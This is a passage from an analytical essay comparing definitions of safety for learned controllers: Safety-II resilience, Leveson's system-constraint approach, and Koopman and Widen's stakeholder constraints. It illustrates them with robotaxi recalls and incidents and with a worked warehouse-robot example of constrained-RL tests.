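Researchers use the word "resilience" for different things. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, Woods (2015) distinguishes four: rebounding from a shock, robustness, stretching to handle surprises at the system's limits, and having a structure that lets the system keep adapting as conditions change. The definitions based on safe states already include something like the first two. Moldovan and Abbeel's robot must be able to return home, and Oh and colleagues' filter withstands any disturbance within a stated bound.

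Woods calls stretching at the limits graceful extensibility. The blog post *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (Surfing Complexity, 2021) quotes the definition as the opposite of brittleness, which is a sudden collapse or failure. According to the post, when a failure is completely new, the operators have to improvise and change the system while it is running. Together, the equipment and its operators can cope with a failure that the equipment could not have handled alone. *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018) also addresses what allows such adaptation to continue as environments and demands change, which Woods calls sustained adaptability.

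The robot that drives towards a wall shows how graceful extensibility differs from robustness. If its filter assumes a dry floor, the robot is brittle, because it works perfectly until the floor gets wet and then crashes. A robot that measured its braking at every stop and kept a longer distance would do better, but only because its designers had foreseen that braking might vary. If they had not, the warehouse staff could still close the aisle, in which case the staff would be providing the graceful extensibility.

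### From people to learning controllers

In 2018 Bragg and Habli applied Safety-II to RL. They observe that a Safety-I argument is valid only as long as designers have correctly predicted how a system will behave and what it will encounter. Nobody can predict everything a system will do once it has learned something new. But an RL system adjusts its behaviour in response to feedback, which they compare to people's everyday adjustments and trade-offs. Its safety might therefore depend on its ability to avoid hazards or deal with them when they arise, as well as on constraints that engineers fixed in advance.

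They also think constraints can sometimes reduce safety. A child who has felt some pain from a hot surface learns not to touch it, and similarly, a system that never makes mistakes may learn less effectively. Constraints may also restrict the system to its engineers' understanding of what is safe, which could be too pessimistic. For example, a car that may never cross a solid white line cannot swerve across it to avoid a child who runs into the road.

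Bragg and Habli expect strict constraints to remain a condition of deployment, and they keep a fail-safe state in their proposed safety argument. They leave open how far to constrain learning, and suggest letting the system make its mistakes in a simulator.

The comparison with the child works because a small burn heals, but it does not extend to a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly. A simulator avoids the crash, but it contains only the hazards its builders thought of, and Safety-II was attractive mainly because it was meant to deal with hazards they had not foreseen.

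### How far the comparison holds

Safety-II began as an account of people. Hollnagel contrasts them with machines, which engineers design to perform almost identically until they fail. People vary because they get tired or bored, because colleagues expect more or less effort from them, and because they look for easier ways to do things. He thinks organisations rely on this ingenuity to cope when their procedures don't fit the situation. Taken literally, his account classes an RL controller as a machine.

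However, Hollnagel's reasons for abandoning Safety-I's assumptions apply quite well to learned policies. He calls a system tractable if people know how it works, can describe it without too much detail, can do so quickly, and can finish before it changes. A frozen neural network policy meets the last condition but not the first two, since nobody knows what most of its weights do. A policy that keeps learning may fail all four. Hollnagel and colleagues also say that technology can run by itself only if engineers have completely specified its environment, which they cannot do for a public road. And when a policy fails to brake, no part of it is broken.

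A policy may not have what makes people resilient. A nurse who departs from a procedure because it would harm the patient relies on understanding what the procedure is for. An RL algorithm has only the reward, and by that measure the delivery vehicle that learned to drive everywhere in reverse had adapted successfully.

People can also learn from a single accident, including one that happened to someone else. RL usually needs far more experience, so it adapts most easily to frequent events. But the surprises that matter most for safety may happen only once.

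The table compares the four abilities with what an ordinary RL controller can do.

| Ability | Frozen policy | Policy that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Chooses actions to suit the state, from a fixed list or range | The same |
| Monitor | Receives only the signals its designers chose | The same, plus the reward |
| Anticipate | Takes account of later rewards, as far as training covered them | Also draws on recent experience |
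| Learn | No | Changes its weights, usually after many trials |

Engineers can add more, such as a detector for unfamiliar inputs. But neither kind of policy can decide that it needs a new sensor or that its reward is wrong, whereas the staff of a heating network can do both.

The surrounding design limits what any controller can do. Leveson's *Safety-III* lists three conditions for people to be resilient: they must be able to tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to prevent a loss, and have some action available that helps. It says that software controllers also need a way to detect hazards and the means to act on them. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement, leaving them without working instruments or the power they needed. The heating controller can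 only change the settings of its devices, so it could not repair a burst pipe however well it learned.

Safety-II therefore fits better when the "system" includes the people around the policy. Hollnagel and colleagues quote Bainbridge's 1983 observation that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator to do the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. In the heating trial, the engineers could intervene in ways that neither the learned controller nor its conventional backup could.

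### What counts as going right

Leveson published one of the field's early books with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but she is now among the sharpest critics of Safety-II. She objects that "go right" has no definition. For example, hospital patients may enjoy their meals, which counts as something going right, but they may enjoy them less when the kitchen cuts the salt for those with heart disease. Successes and harms can also rise together, as when a chemical plant produces more chemicals and more pollution.

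A growing delivery fleet shows how serious this is. The figures are invented.

| | Deliveries | Went right | Injured someone | Share that went right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Next year | 100,000 | 99,990 | 10 | 99.99% |

Hollnagel and colleagues say that the more acceptable outcomes there are, the higher the level of safety. If they mean the number of acceptable outcomes, a fleet that makes ten times as many deliveries at the same injury rate becomes ten times safer while injuring ten times as many people. If they mean the share, and every delivery either goes right or goes wrong, then the share that goes right is one minus the share that goes wrong, so the failure-centred and resilience-centred definitions always rank policies in the same order.

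The failure-centred and resilience-centred definitions differ on a robot that never leaves its depot. It injures nobody, so it is perfectly safe if safety means few things going wrong. But it makes no deliveries, so it is not safe under Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. This matters for RL because designers can make a controller look safe by making it so cautious that it does very little. Doing too little is a safety problem for a ventilator, which endangers its patient if it stops, but only a nuisance for a delivery robot.

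A defender can also say that Safety-II counts an outcome as a success only if it is both intended and acceptable, so meeting a production quota while poisoning a river would not qualify. This answers the chemical plant example, but someone then has to list the unacceptable outcomes, which is also how failure-centred engineers start.

### Learning from success

Leveson judges that overconfidence after a run of successes causes most major accidents. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how its operators worked combined to give a patient a massive overdose. She also cites Jens Rasmussen's argument that people seeking efficiency drift towards the limits of safe behaviour and discover them only by crossing them. For example, staff who skip a step without anything bad happening learn to keep skipping it.

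This is a strong objection to treating success as proof of safety, which Hollnagel and colleagues do not quite do. They tell managers to stay alert to the possibility of failure and warn against confirmation bias. They want to study how success comes about, and one of Leveson's own cases shows why that could help. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, because patients in similar cases had never needed it. This operation was new to the hospital and did require the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, everyone thought somebody else was responsible, and the electronic record did not make clear who was. Leveson uses the case to argue for redesigning the whole system. But the nurse was working as usual, and someone who had studied how the staff normally divided this task might have noticed the gap before the operation.

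Leveson sees little sense in Hollnagel's claim that things go right and wrong in the same way. She says investigators already know why brakes usually stop a car, because engineers designed them to, and need to find out why the brakes failed in a particular accident.

Her reply is convincing for brakes but much less so for a learned policy, because nobody designed the rule that makes the policy work. Suppose a policy has braked for thousands of pedestrians and then hits a man who is standing still. The same weights produced both results. If engineers discover that the policy had always relied on the movement of people's legs, that explains both the successes and the accident. RL may therefore be one of the better fields for applying this part of Safety-II.

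### Evidence and the case for combining both

Leveson also says that engineers don't practise Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone gets an infection, and engineers have tried to prevent accidents in advance for at least a century. Engineers also don't see people mainly as a liability. She says safety is the main reason the American aviation regulator, the FAA, is resisting airlines that want only one pilot in the cockpit.

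The methods in the earlier sections support her on the first point. Engineers draw fault trees before an accident, and ISO 21448 has them search for dangerous scenarios before release. The white papers acknowledge that Safety-I also responds to risks that nobody has yet suffered from, but the label "reactive" is still misleading. This also weakens the case for a resilience-centred definition in RL. Bragg and Habli describe traditional methods as looking for the failures of specific components, but ISO 21448, published four years after their paper, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken.

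Others object to the lack of evidence. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, reviews Safety-II together with related movements in workplace safety. He reports that one review of 472 contributions to resilience engineering found none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance, and that another, of 46 works on safety management, found no quantitative tests. He adds that Hollnagel keeps changing the definition, and that supporters have not said what they would measure in place of injuries. Because supporters mostly rely on existing methods, it would also be hard to tell whether any improvement came from the new ideas. He does mention one new tool, the functional resonance analysis method, which maps the tasks in a piece of work and how variations in one affect the others.

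These are good reasons to doubt that Safety-II has reduced injuries, at least up to 2020, but they do not show that it fails. Cooper also offers some indirect evidence against it. Australian construction firms have used positive indicators of safety since 1994, but reliable links between these and safety outcomes are rare. However, the indicators mostly record what management does, not how workers cope with surprises. He also notes that formal safety structures halved the rate of fatal incidents in deep-sea fishing, where captains otherwise decide alone and keep fishing in worsening conditions. That is evidence for rules, but not direct evidence against Safety-II, because the captains were not following it.

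The main reply to the critics is that Hollnagel and colleagues recommend both approaches in their white papers. They call the two complementary, accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods, and want Safety-II for the growing number that are not. Cooper also sees some room for combining them. He suggests that a gas site might use strict control in areas with toxic gas and looser control in the offices.

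Treating Safety-II as a supplement to the older methods makes the position more reasonable but less distinctive. It then need not replace their definition of safety, and it mostly adds advice on what to study and how to prepare. The disagreement about constraints also becomes one of degree. Hollnagel has written that constraining variation cannot prevent failures, because it would affect good outcomes too. Leveson answers with the example of cockpit door locks, which pilots use to keep attackers out. In the Germanwings crash, a suicidal co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out. Leveson still thinks the lock is right, because attackers are a much more likely danger. Crews now have override codes, so the constraint remains but leaves some room to adapt.

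### What the definition would have to specify for a policy

Vert and Sharpanskykh (2026), in *The Resilience of Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, found 484 ways of conceptualising resilience in 88 review articles. The most common elements are something positive, negative events, actions, and constraints on those actions. Vert and Sharpanskykh conclude that scholars agree more than they appear to. But to apply these four elements to a delivery robot, an engineer would still have to specify each one.

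| Element | What the engineer has to decide | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Something positive | Which outcomes count as success? | The goods arrive undamaged within an hour and nobody is hurt |
| Negative events | Which disturbances must the robot cope with? | Rain, roadworks, a dead camera |
| Actions | What may adapt, and how? | The policy stays frozen, but a remote operator can take over |
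| Constraints | What must hold in the meantime? | The robot stays below walking pace near people |

Whether a system counts as safe under this definition can depend on what the system includes. A robot that stops and calls for help has failed to adapt if the system is the policy alone, but it may have done exactly what it should if the system also includes the remote operator.

The engineer also has to decide how to combine results from different conditions. One option is the average share of successes,

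$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\big[\Pr_{\pi}(\text{acceptable outcome} \mid \theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is a set of conditions, such as an icy road with a dead camera, and $D$ describes how often each set occurs. Like other averages, this one can hide bad results in rare conditions, so an engineer might use the lowest success rate over all the conditions instead. "Succeeding under varying conditions" is compatible with both.

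"As many as possible" also doesn't specify how often a system must succeed to count as safe. A policy that succeeds on 97% of trips may be the best anyone can build and still be too dangerous to use. The threshold would have to come from somewhere else, such as the tolerable level of risk.

Unforeseen conditions are the hardest to account for, because the engineer cannot put them in $D$. Independent testers can partly solve this by choosing disturbances and keeping them secret from the designers. A good result would then show that the system copes with some disturbances its designers did not prepare it for, although only ones the testers thought of. If the policy keeps learning, the testers need new disturbances for each test, because the policy will already have experienced the old ones.

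## Safety as constraints enforced across the whole system

Counting failures and counting successes both start from outcomes. Leveson finds "right" and "wrong" too vague and instead asks whether anything keeps the system out of the states that lead to losses, an approach she calls Safety-III. Koopman and Widen reach a similar position from robotaxi incidents. They consider a system acceptable when it meets every constraint that the people affected place on it, of which a limit on risk is only one.

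### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders (everyone with something to lose) find unacceptable. Engineers try to eliminate the hazards that could lead to those losses or, failing that, to control them. She puts little emphasis on probability, partly because people dispute how accurately it can be estimated for complex systems that keep changing.

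Leveson attributes an accident to inadequate control of a hazard, whereas a fault tree traces it back to the events that set it off. Her controls include anything from a relief valve to a staffing rule or a law. Investigators using her approach ask why the controls together let the hazard arise, rather than looking for a root cause.

Her reason is that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact. A hospital laboratory may analyse a blood sample correctly, and a doctor may respond correctly to the result on the screen, but the patient can still be harmed if the records system delivers the result a day late. Checking the laboratory and the doctor separately would not reveal the problem.

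This is also why reliability and safety can conflict. In Leveson's example, a gun fired in an empty desert and the same gun fired in a crowded shopping centre are equally reliable, but only the first is safe. Making a dangerous procedure more reliable can make the system less safe. Similarly, with more training on the same bad reward, the delivery vehicle that learned to drive everywhere in reverse would do so more consistently. Making a system safer can also make it less reliable. A robot that stops whenever its camera image is unclear is safer near people but less reliable as a courier.

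Leveson adds that safety depends on context while reliability does not. This overstates the difference, since a learned policy's error rate also varies with its surroundings. But reliability still does not guarantee safety, because even a policy that does its task perfectly everywhere may have the wrong task.

### Analysing a robot and its supervisor

Leveson's hazard analysis method starts from losses and examines everyone and everything that could prevent them. Suppose an RL policy drives each robot in a delivery fleet, and one remote operator supervises twenty robots. The analysis would go as follows.

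1. The analysts ask the people affected which losses they will not accept. Pedestrians name injury, customers name ruined goods, and the ambulance service names delay.
2. The analysts identify the hazards and turn each into a constraint. One hazard is a robot standing in an ambulance's way, so the constraint might be that a robot must clear the way within ten seconds.
3. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back.
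4. For each control action, they ask when it would be hazardous to take it, to leave it out, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
5. They look for reasons why this might happen, such as missing feedback or a wrong picture of the situation.
6. They change the design and go through the steps again.

The control structure from step 3 might look like this:

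| Controller | Controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Motors | Speed, steering | Cameras, wheel sensors |
| Remote operator | Robots | Stop, resume, choose a route | Video, alerts |
| Training engineers | Policy | Set the reward, retrain | Driving logs |
| Fleet manager | Operators and engineers | Staffing, rules, delivery targets | Incident reports, delivery times |
| City | Company | Permits, suspensions | Complaints, accident reports |

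For example, the operator creates a hazard by commanding the robot to resume driving when a child is standing in front of it, or by withholding that command when the robot has stopped in front of an ambulance.

The operator could fail to give it in time for several reasons. The robot may ask for help only when the policy's confidence is low, but confidence can be high in unfamiliar scenes. The operator may also be busy. If each of the twenty robots needs a minute of help every fifteen minutes, they create 80 minutes of work per hour for one person. The manager may not know this, because the incident reports list collisions but not blocked ambulances. Or the engineers may have retrained the policy, while the operator still expects the robots to pull aside unprompted, as the old version did.

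No component has failed in any of these cases, so a list of component failures would probably omit them. The retraining case is specific to learning systems. The new policy may be better than the old one on every test and still make the system more dangerous, because the operator's expectations are still based on the old policy.

Leveson ranks eliminating a hazard first, making it rarer second, and limiting the damage last. Hospitals can stop staff from connecting a feeding tube to a drip by buying connectors that do not fit each other, although universal connectors are cheaper. The fleet's managers could eliminate the hazard on the ambulance station's access road by keeping robots off it. They could also hire more operators, or let ambulance crews push a robot aside. Adding a reward penalty for blocking ambulances, which might be an RL engineer's first idea, only makes the hazard rarer.

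Feedback needs the same care as control. Leveson describes organisations that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Employees responded by hiding minor incidents, and because nobody investigated these, serious accidents increased. This is the human version of reward hacking, and it could happen in the fleet if the manager's bonus depended on the incident reports.

The human supervisor's role in the structure is a practical concern for robotaxis. US Senator Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the remote assistants who guide self-driving cars through difficult situations, after finding that companies' standards and qualifications for them vary widely.

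In Safety-III, resilience means the whole system can keep enforcing its safety constraints when something unplanned happens. The purpose of adaptation is therefore fixed, while Safety-II leaves it more open. Leveson accepts that designers can't give any controller unlimited information or means to act, so resilience will always have limits.

The evidence that the approach reduces accidents is mostly indirect. Leveson attributes aviation's safety record to designing the whole system for safety, but advocates of risk targets can cite the same record for their approach. She calls the first applications in healthcare very promising. The analysis doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so a company that can't afford every remedy needs another way to choose which remedies to fund.

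### A recall with nothing broken

Waymo's recall over school buses closely fits Leveson's account of safety. Waymo's cars and the other automated vehicles discussed below use learned driving systems that were not necessarily trained by RL, so their incidents are evidence about learned controllers in traffic, not about RL in particular.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation in October after a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped for a bus and then drove around it, passing close to students who were getting off.

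Waymo explained one cause of such incidents in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had one rule for staying stopped at a school bus and another for not getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two rules had not caused this problem until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some encounters, the software then classified the stopped car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

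A change to one part of the software had altered the interaction between two others, although each rule was sensible on its own. Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. By 17 November, all 3,067 affected vehicles had received an update that stops the software from putting the priority-vehicle rule above staying stopped for the bus. In those eight weeks, the behaviour led to 12 citations and no collisions.

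Incidents with school buses continued after the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes a filing in which the agency said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March. The inquiry does not establish that the remedy was inadequate, and the later incidents may have a different cause, but they show that repairing one known conflict between rules was not enough to enforce the constraint.

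Other parts of the control structure were also weak. Texas authorities sent Waymo a letter that listed 19 illegal passings and asked it to stop driving at certain times. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it considered its software changes sufficient. The authorities had good feedback about the hazard, but their control was weak because Waymo could refuse the request.

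### Koopman and Widen's definitions

Koopman and Widen start from what human drivers do besides steering. Drivers decide whether the weather is too bad to continue, make way for fire engines, interpret traffic rules and take the blame when something goes wrong. Safety standards could leave these tasks out when a person was always driving. Koopman and Widen want definitions of safety to include them for vehicles that have no human driver.

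| Term | Proposed definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An adverse outcome, including harm to people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the system itself, and "negative societal externalities" | ISO 26262 counts only injury to people. A blocked fire engine now counts too, whoever is to blame |
| Risk | The probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, combined with how important the consequences are to stakeholders | Patterns count as well as single events, and importance to stakeholders replaces severity |
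| Safety constraint | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system | Acceptable risk becomes one constraint on a longer list |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints | The argument is about constraints instead of overall risk, and it no longer covers only a stated environment |

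A system has acceptable safety if it meets all its safety constraints and a safety case shows this. Koopman and Widen avoid the word "safe" on its own, because it doesn't specify who has to find the safety acceptable.

The change is easier to see in symbols. If harm $i$ has probability $p_i$ and severity $s_i$, an overall limit on risk is a single condition:

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i \le R_{\max}$$

Koopman and Widen's test has as many conditions as there are constraints:

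$$g_k(\text{system}) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, K$$

The risk limit is the case $g_1 = R - R_{\max}$. "Safer than a human driver" could be $g_2$, and a cap on harm to pedestrians $g_3$. Koopman (2025), in *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, describes this as satisfying many constraints instead of optimising risk.

This approach only partly overlaps with constrained RL. Some constraints translate easily into a cost that a policy can learn to limit, such as time spent in a fire engine's path. Others do not depend on the policy. For example, a city might object to a company doing most of its test driving in one poor neighbourhood. The fleet could break that constraint even if every car drove perfectly, because managers choose where to send the cars.

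Risk assessments change when they count patterns of harm as well as total damage. Ten unrelated scrapes and ten collisions with parked fire engines might do the same damage, but the collisions reveal a problem that somebody should have fixed. Koopman and Widen describe a driver-assistance system that repeatedly hit emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall was based on this pattern because investigators had no single defect they could reproduce.

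The new definition of a safety case also limits when makers can dismiss a hazard as outside the case. A safety case for gas canisters in a cool storeroom can ignore hot vans, because staff control where the canisters go. A driverless car, however, may meet a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast. Even if heavy rain is outside the car's operating conditions, the proposed definition requires its makers to show that the car detects that it has left those conditions and responds acceptably, unless the case assigns this job to a person.

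A learned system has difficulty recognising when it has reached the limits of what it can handle. If a self-driving car's training data contained few people in yellow clothing, its software may not identify a construction worker in yellow as somebody directing traffic, or even as a person. Nothing then indicates that the car has reached its limits.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

Most of the evidence for these definitions comes from robotaxis. In 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then lost track of the person, and the robotaxi pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

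Cruise portrayed this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. Koopman and Widen respond that no vehicle should move after hitting somebody until it has located them. This constraint does not require estimating how often pedestrians land in front of robotaxis. But the case only weakly supports new definitions, because the victim suffered physical injury and an engineer using ISO 21448 could call the missing rule an insufficient specification.

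The reports from San Francisco's emergency services are stronger evidence. The services listed at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. In some of these cases, the car stopped because it couldn't handle the situation safely. Stopping lowered its own chance of a crash but blocked people on their way to an emergency. No report definitively showed that the interference harmed anyone, but the fire department clearly considered it a safety problem.

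Koopman asks what severity a design team should give to blocking a fire truck. The answer depends on what is burning and who is inside, which the team can't know. A rule is easier to write, and Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should leave the traffic lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the robotaxi's software estimates.

They also point out that 11 of the 74 reports came from around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. This may be less unfair than it looks, because the area has some of the busiest emergency services in the country, which gives robotaxis more chances to get in the way. Telling whether the cars behave worse there would require the number of emergency calls in each district, but more blocked ambulances are a problem for residents whatever the rate per call.

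Robotaxis have also stopped in groups. People attributed one such stoppage to a concert that had overloaded the mobile phone network and cut off cars on a street unconnected with the event. A line of stopped cars can close a street, while a single one is only a nuisance. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, when many cars could lose contact just as rescuers most needed the roads. Someone analysing one vehicle at a time could rate stopping as the safe response and miss the danger of many cars stopping together.

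### Regulators in 2026

Newer incidents fit the same pattern. In a July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) reported that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejected the excuse that these were rare "edge cases".

In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo emphasised that the construction site incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the department cited "recurring incursions", so it treated a pattern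 of broken constraints as sufficient grounds for the ban.

Days later, Waymo issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

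These decisions show that regulators already act on more than injury counts, but they also suggest that existing terms can cover more than injuries. In its letter, NHTSA calls the cars' behaviour at emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448. If that term covers blocked ambulances, the case for new definitions is weaker. Koopman and Widen expected this objection. They argue that companies that mainly want to comply with a standard have a strong incentive to read its definitions in whatever way costs least to meet, so a standard should state directly what it requires. That is plausible, and the letter is some evidence for it, since ISO 21448 had been in force for four years and the cars were still blocking ambulances.

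According to Waymo's report to NHTSA (2026), one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, the injury is a loss even if a court finds the car blameless, so engineers would have to ask whether a car should drive more slowly past double-parked vehicles outside a school in the morning.

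### Conflicting and missing constraints

Different people's constraints can contradict each other. In the school bus recall, for example, one rule required the car to stay and another required it to go. If acceptable safety requires meeting every constraint, no system can achieve it when two constraints are incompatible.

Koopman and Widen could answer that such a result is useful. When the constraints can't all be met, somebody has to decide which one to relax, whereas a weighted sum of harms would settle the conflict without anyone noticing. The decision is sometimes easy. The law requires cars to stay stopped for a school bus, so the rule about not impeding traffic needs an exception. It is harder when the Texas authorities want robotaxis off the road at certain times and the company wants to keep driving. Neither Leveson nor Koopman and Widen provide a rule for that. Koopman's formal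 definition requires every constraint to hold, although his presentation calls for "net acceptability across all stakeholders", which sounds as if a gain for some could outweigh an objection from others.

Another question is who may add to the list. City transport officials are obvious stakeholders, and they sent NHTSA a long set of recommendations in NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). Koopman raises a more doubtful candidate, the public. He suspects that people judge each robotaxi crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves, and asks whether manufacturers should treat this as a further constraint. If they did, a car could fail the test because of a crash that looked easy to avoid on video but wasn't.

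The list of constraints may also never be complete. Koopman and Widen expect many hazards that are each very rare, so some will remain after release, and some requirements will come from future court decisions. Yet their safety case has to cover a "comprehensive" set of constraints, and no engineer can prove that a set is comprehensive.

They respond by making updating part of the definition of safety engineering, which continues for the system's whole life and includes feedback from the field. Waymo's response to its school bus cases shows why updating is valuable, but the update took eight weeks from the first known case to full deployment, and the cars kept passing buses in the meantime. Risk assessments have the same weakness, because they can't include the risks of hazards that nobody has identified. A constraint such as "Do not block an ambulance" has one advantage here, because it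 applies whatever the reason for the blockage, while a risk estimate needs a probability for each reason. But such a broad rule is also harder to test.

### When a constraint raises total harm

Koopman and Widen acknowledge the objection that a constraint might make a system less safe overall. NHTSA recalled one driving system because its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that full stops led to 12 injuries a year from rear-end collisions, while rolling stops led to 5 from rear-end collisions and 3 among pedestrians. Requiring full stops would then mean 4 more injuries a year.

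They would still require full stops, because software that made rolling stops would break traffic law as a matter of policy, and its maker could be liable for negligence if a car hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected. Rolling stops would also move harm from passengers to pedestrians, as the automated vehicles in the hypothetical city did. The four extra injuries would still occur, and somebody who cares only about the total will reject the constraint.

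California's freeway ban raises the same issue on a larger scale. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation of Waymo. The investigation cited company data showing far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but it also reported disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The ban could increase injuries by sending passengers back to human-driven cars if Waymo's advantage also holds on freeways. But if its cars keep entering closed lanes, one may eventually kill a road worker, which past crash data would not have predicted.

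Designers can reduce the problem by including total harm among the constraints, for example by requiring that the vehicles do no more harm than human drivers. They can then choose the least harmful design that satisfies the whole list:

$$\min_{\text{design}} R \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k(\text{design}) \le 0 \text{ for every } k$$

Solving this with and without a given constraint gives an estimate of how much total harm the constraint adds. In the stop sign example, the estimate is four injuries a year. The people insisting on full stops would then have to justify those extra injuries, and the company would have to explain why pedestrians should accept the alternative.

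## Do the definitions disagree? One robot judged by each

In the stop sign example, a limit on total harm favours rolling stops, while a constraint taken from traffic law forbids them. The other definitions can also disagree about a single machine, and in a small enough example we can calculate where.

A warehouse robot carries goods past a packing area that only people may enter. Its engineers have trained three policies and must choose one. All the numbers for this robot are invented. The ones below describe routine trips, when every aisle is open.

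- Policy A cuts across a corner of the people-only zone and spends 1 second there on every trip.
- Policy B stays out of the zone on 98% of trips. On the other 2% it gets stuck inside for 40 seconds before it frees itself.
- Policy C never enters the zone. But on 10% of trips it stops and waits until a person restarts it, and on a tenth of those (1% of all trips) it is blocking a fire exit.

### Verdicts on routine trips

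| Test | What the definition limits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time in the zone is at most 1 s | Cost | Pass (1.0 s) | Pass (0.8 s) | Pass (0 s) |
| Mean of the worst 5% of trips is at most 1 s | Cost | Pass (1 s) | Fail (16 s) | Pass (0 s) |
| Chance of entering the zone is at most 5% | Cost | Fail (100%) | Pass (2%) | Pass (0%) |
| At most 1 s in the zone on every trip | Cost | Pass (1 s) | Fail (40 s on some trips) | Pass (0 s) |
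| Never enters the zone | Permitted states | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Can always resume unaided | Return to permitted states | Pass | Pass | Fail (10% of trips) |
| Never blocks a fire exit | Constraints on the whole system | Pass | Pass | Fail (1% of trips) |

B's expected time in the zone is 2% of 40 seconds, or 0.8 seconds. The worst 5% of its trips are the 2% on which it gets stuck and another 3% on which it spends no time there, so their mean is (2 × 40 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 16 seconds.

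Each policy fails at least one test. The limit on expected time is the only test that all three policies pass, and it is the limit RL researchers use most. An engineer who relied on it alone would have no reason to reject any of them.

Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint by the level of safety the application needs. They expect limits that hold with probability one to give more safety but usually less reward than limits on an average. This advice is sensible, but the tests differ in more than strictness. A meets a limit that holds on every trip but fails the 5% limit on entry, which tolerates occasional violations, while B fails the first and meets the second.

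Published safety evidence can mix up these tests. Imrie and colleagues require their simulated delivery vehicle to spend no more than 20 steps in a damaging zone, because their hazard analysis found that a total of about 20 steps could put the goods at substantial risk. The limit applies to every mission, but they report averages of 15.94 steps per mission in the developers' tests and 15.51 in the verification team's general tests. The average would be about the same if 16 missions in 100 spent 100 steps in the zone and the rest spent none. When the verification team started the vehicle close to an obstacle, even the average exceeded the limit, at 23.48 steps.

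### Choosing between A and B

Whether A or B is safer depends on how heavily we weigh the bad trips. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine a government agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it might incur, and the agency measures the robot's risk by the size of the deposit. A risk-neutral agency would ask for the expected cost, while an extremely cautious one would ask for the cost of the worst possible outcome.

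They propose six conditions that any sensible rule for setting the deposit should meet. One of them, monotonicity, says that if one robot never costs more than another, its deposit must not be larger. Some popular rules break this condition. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and a rival costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same situations. The rival never costs less, but a rule that adds the variance to the average gives it a lower risk, 3.44 compared with 3.75, because its costs are less spread out.

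Limits on the chance of exceeding some cost ignore how large the excess is. If B got stuck for 40 minutes instead of 40 seconds, it would still enter the zone on only 2% of trips and pass the 5% test. Majumdar and Pavone consider these limits suitable for yes-or-no events, such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size.

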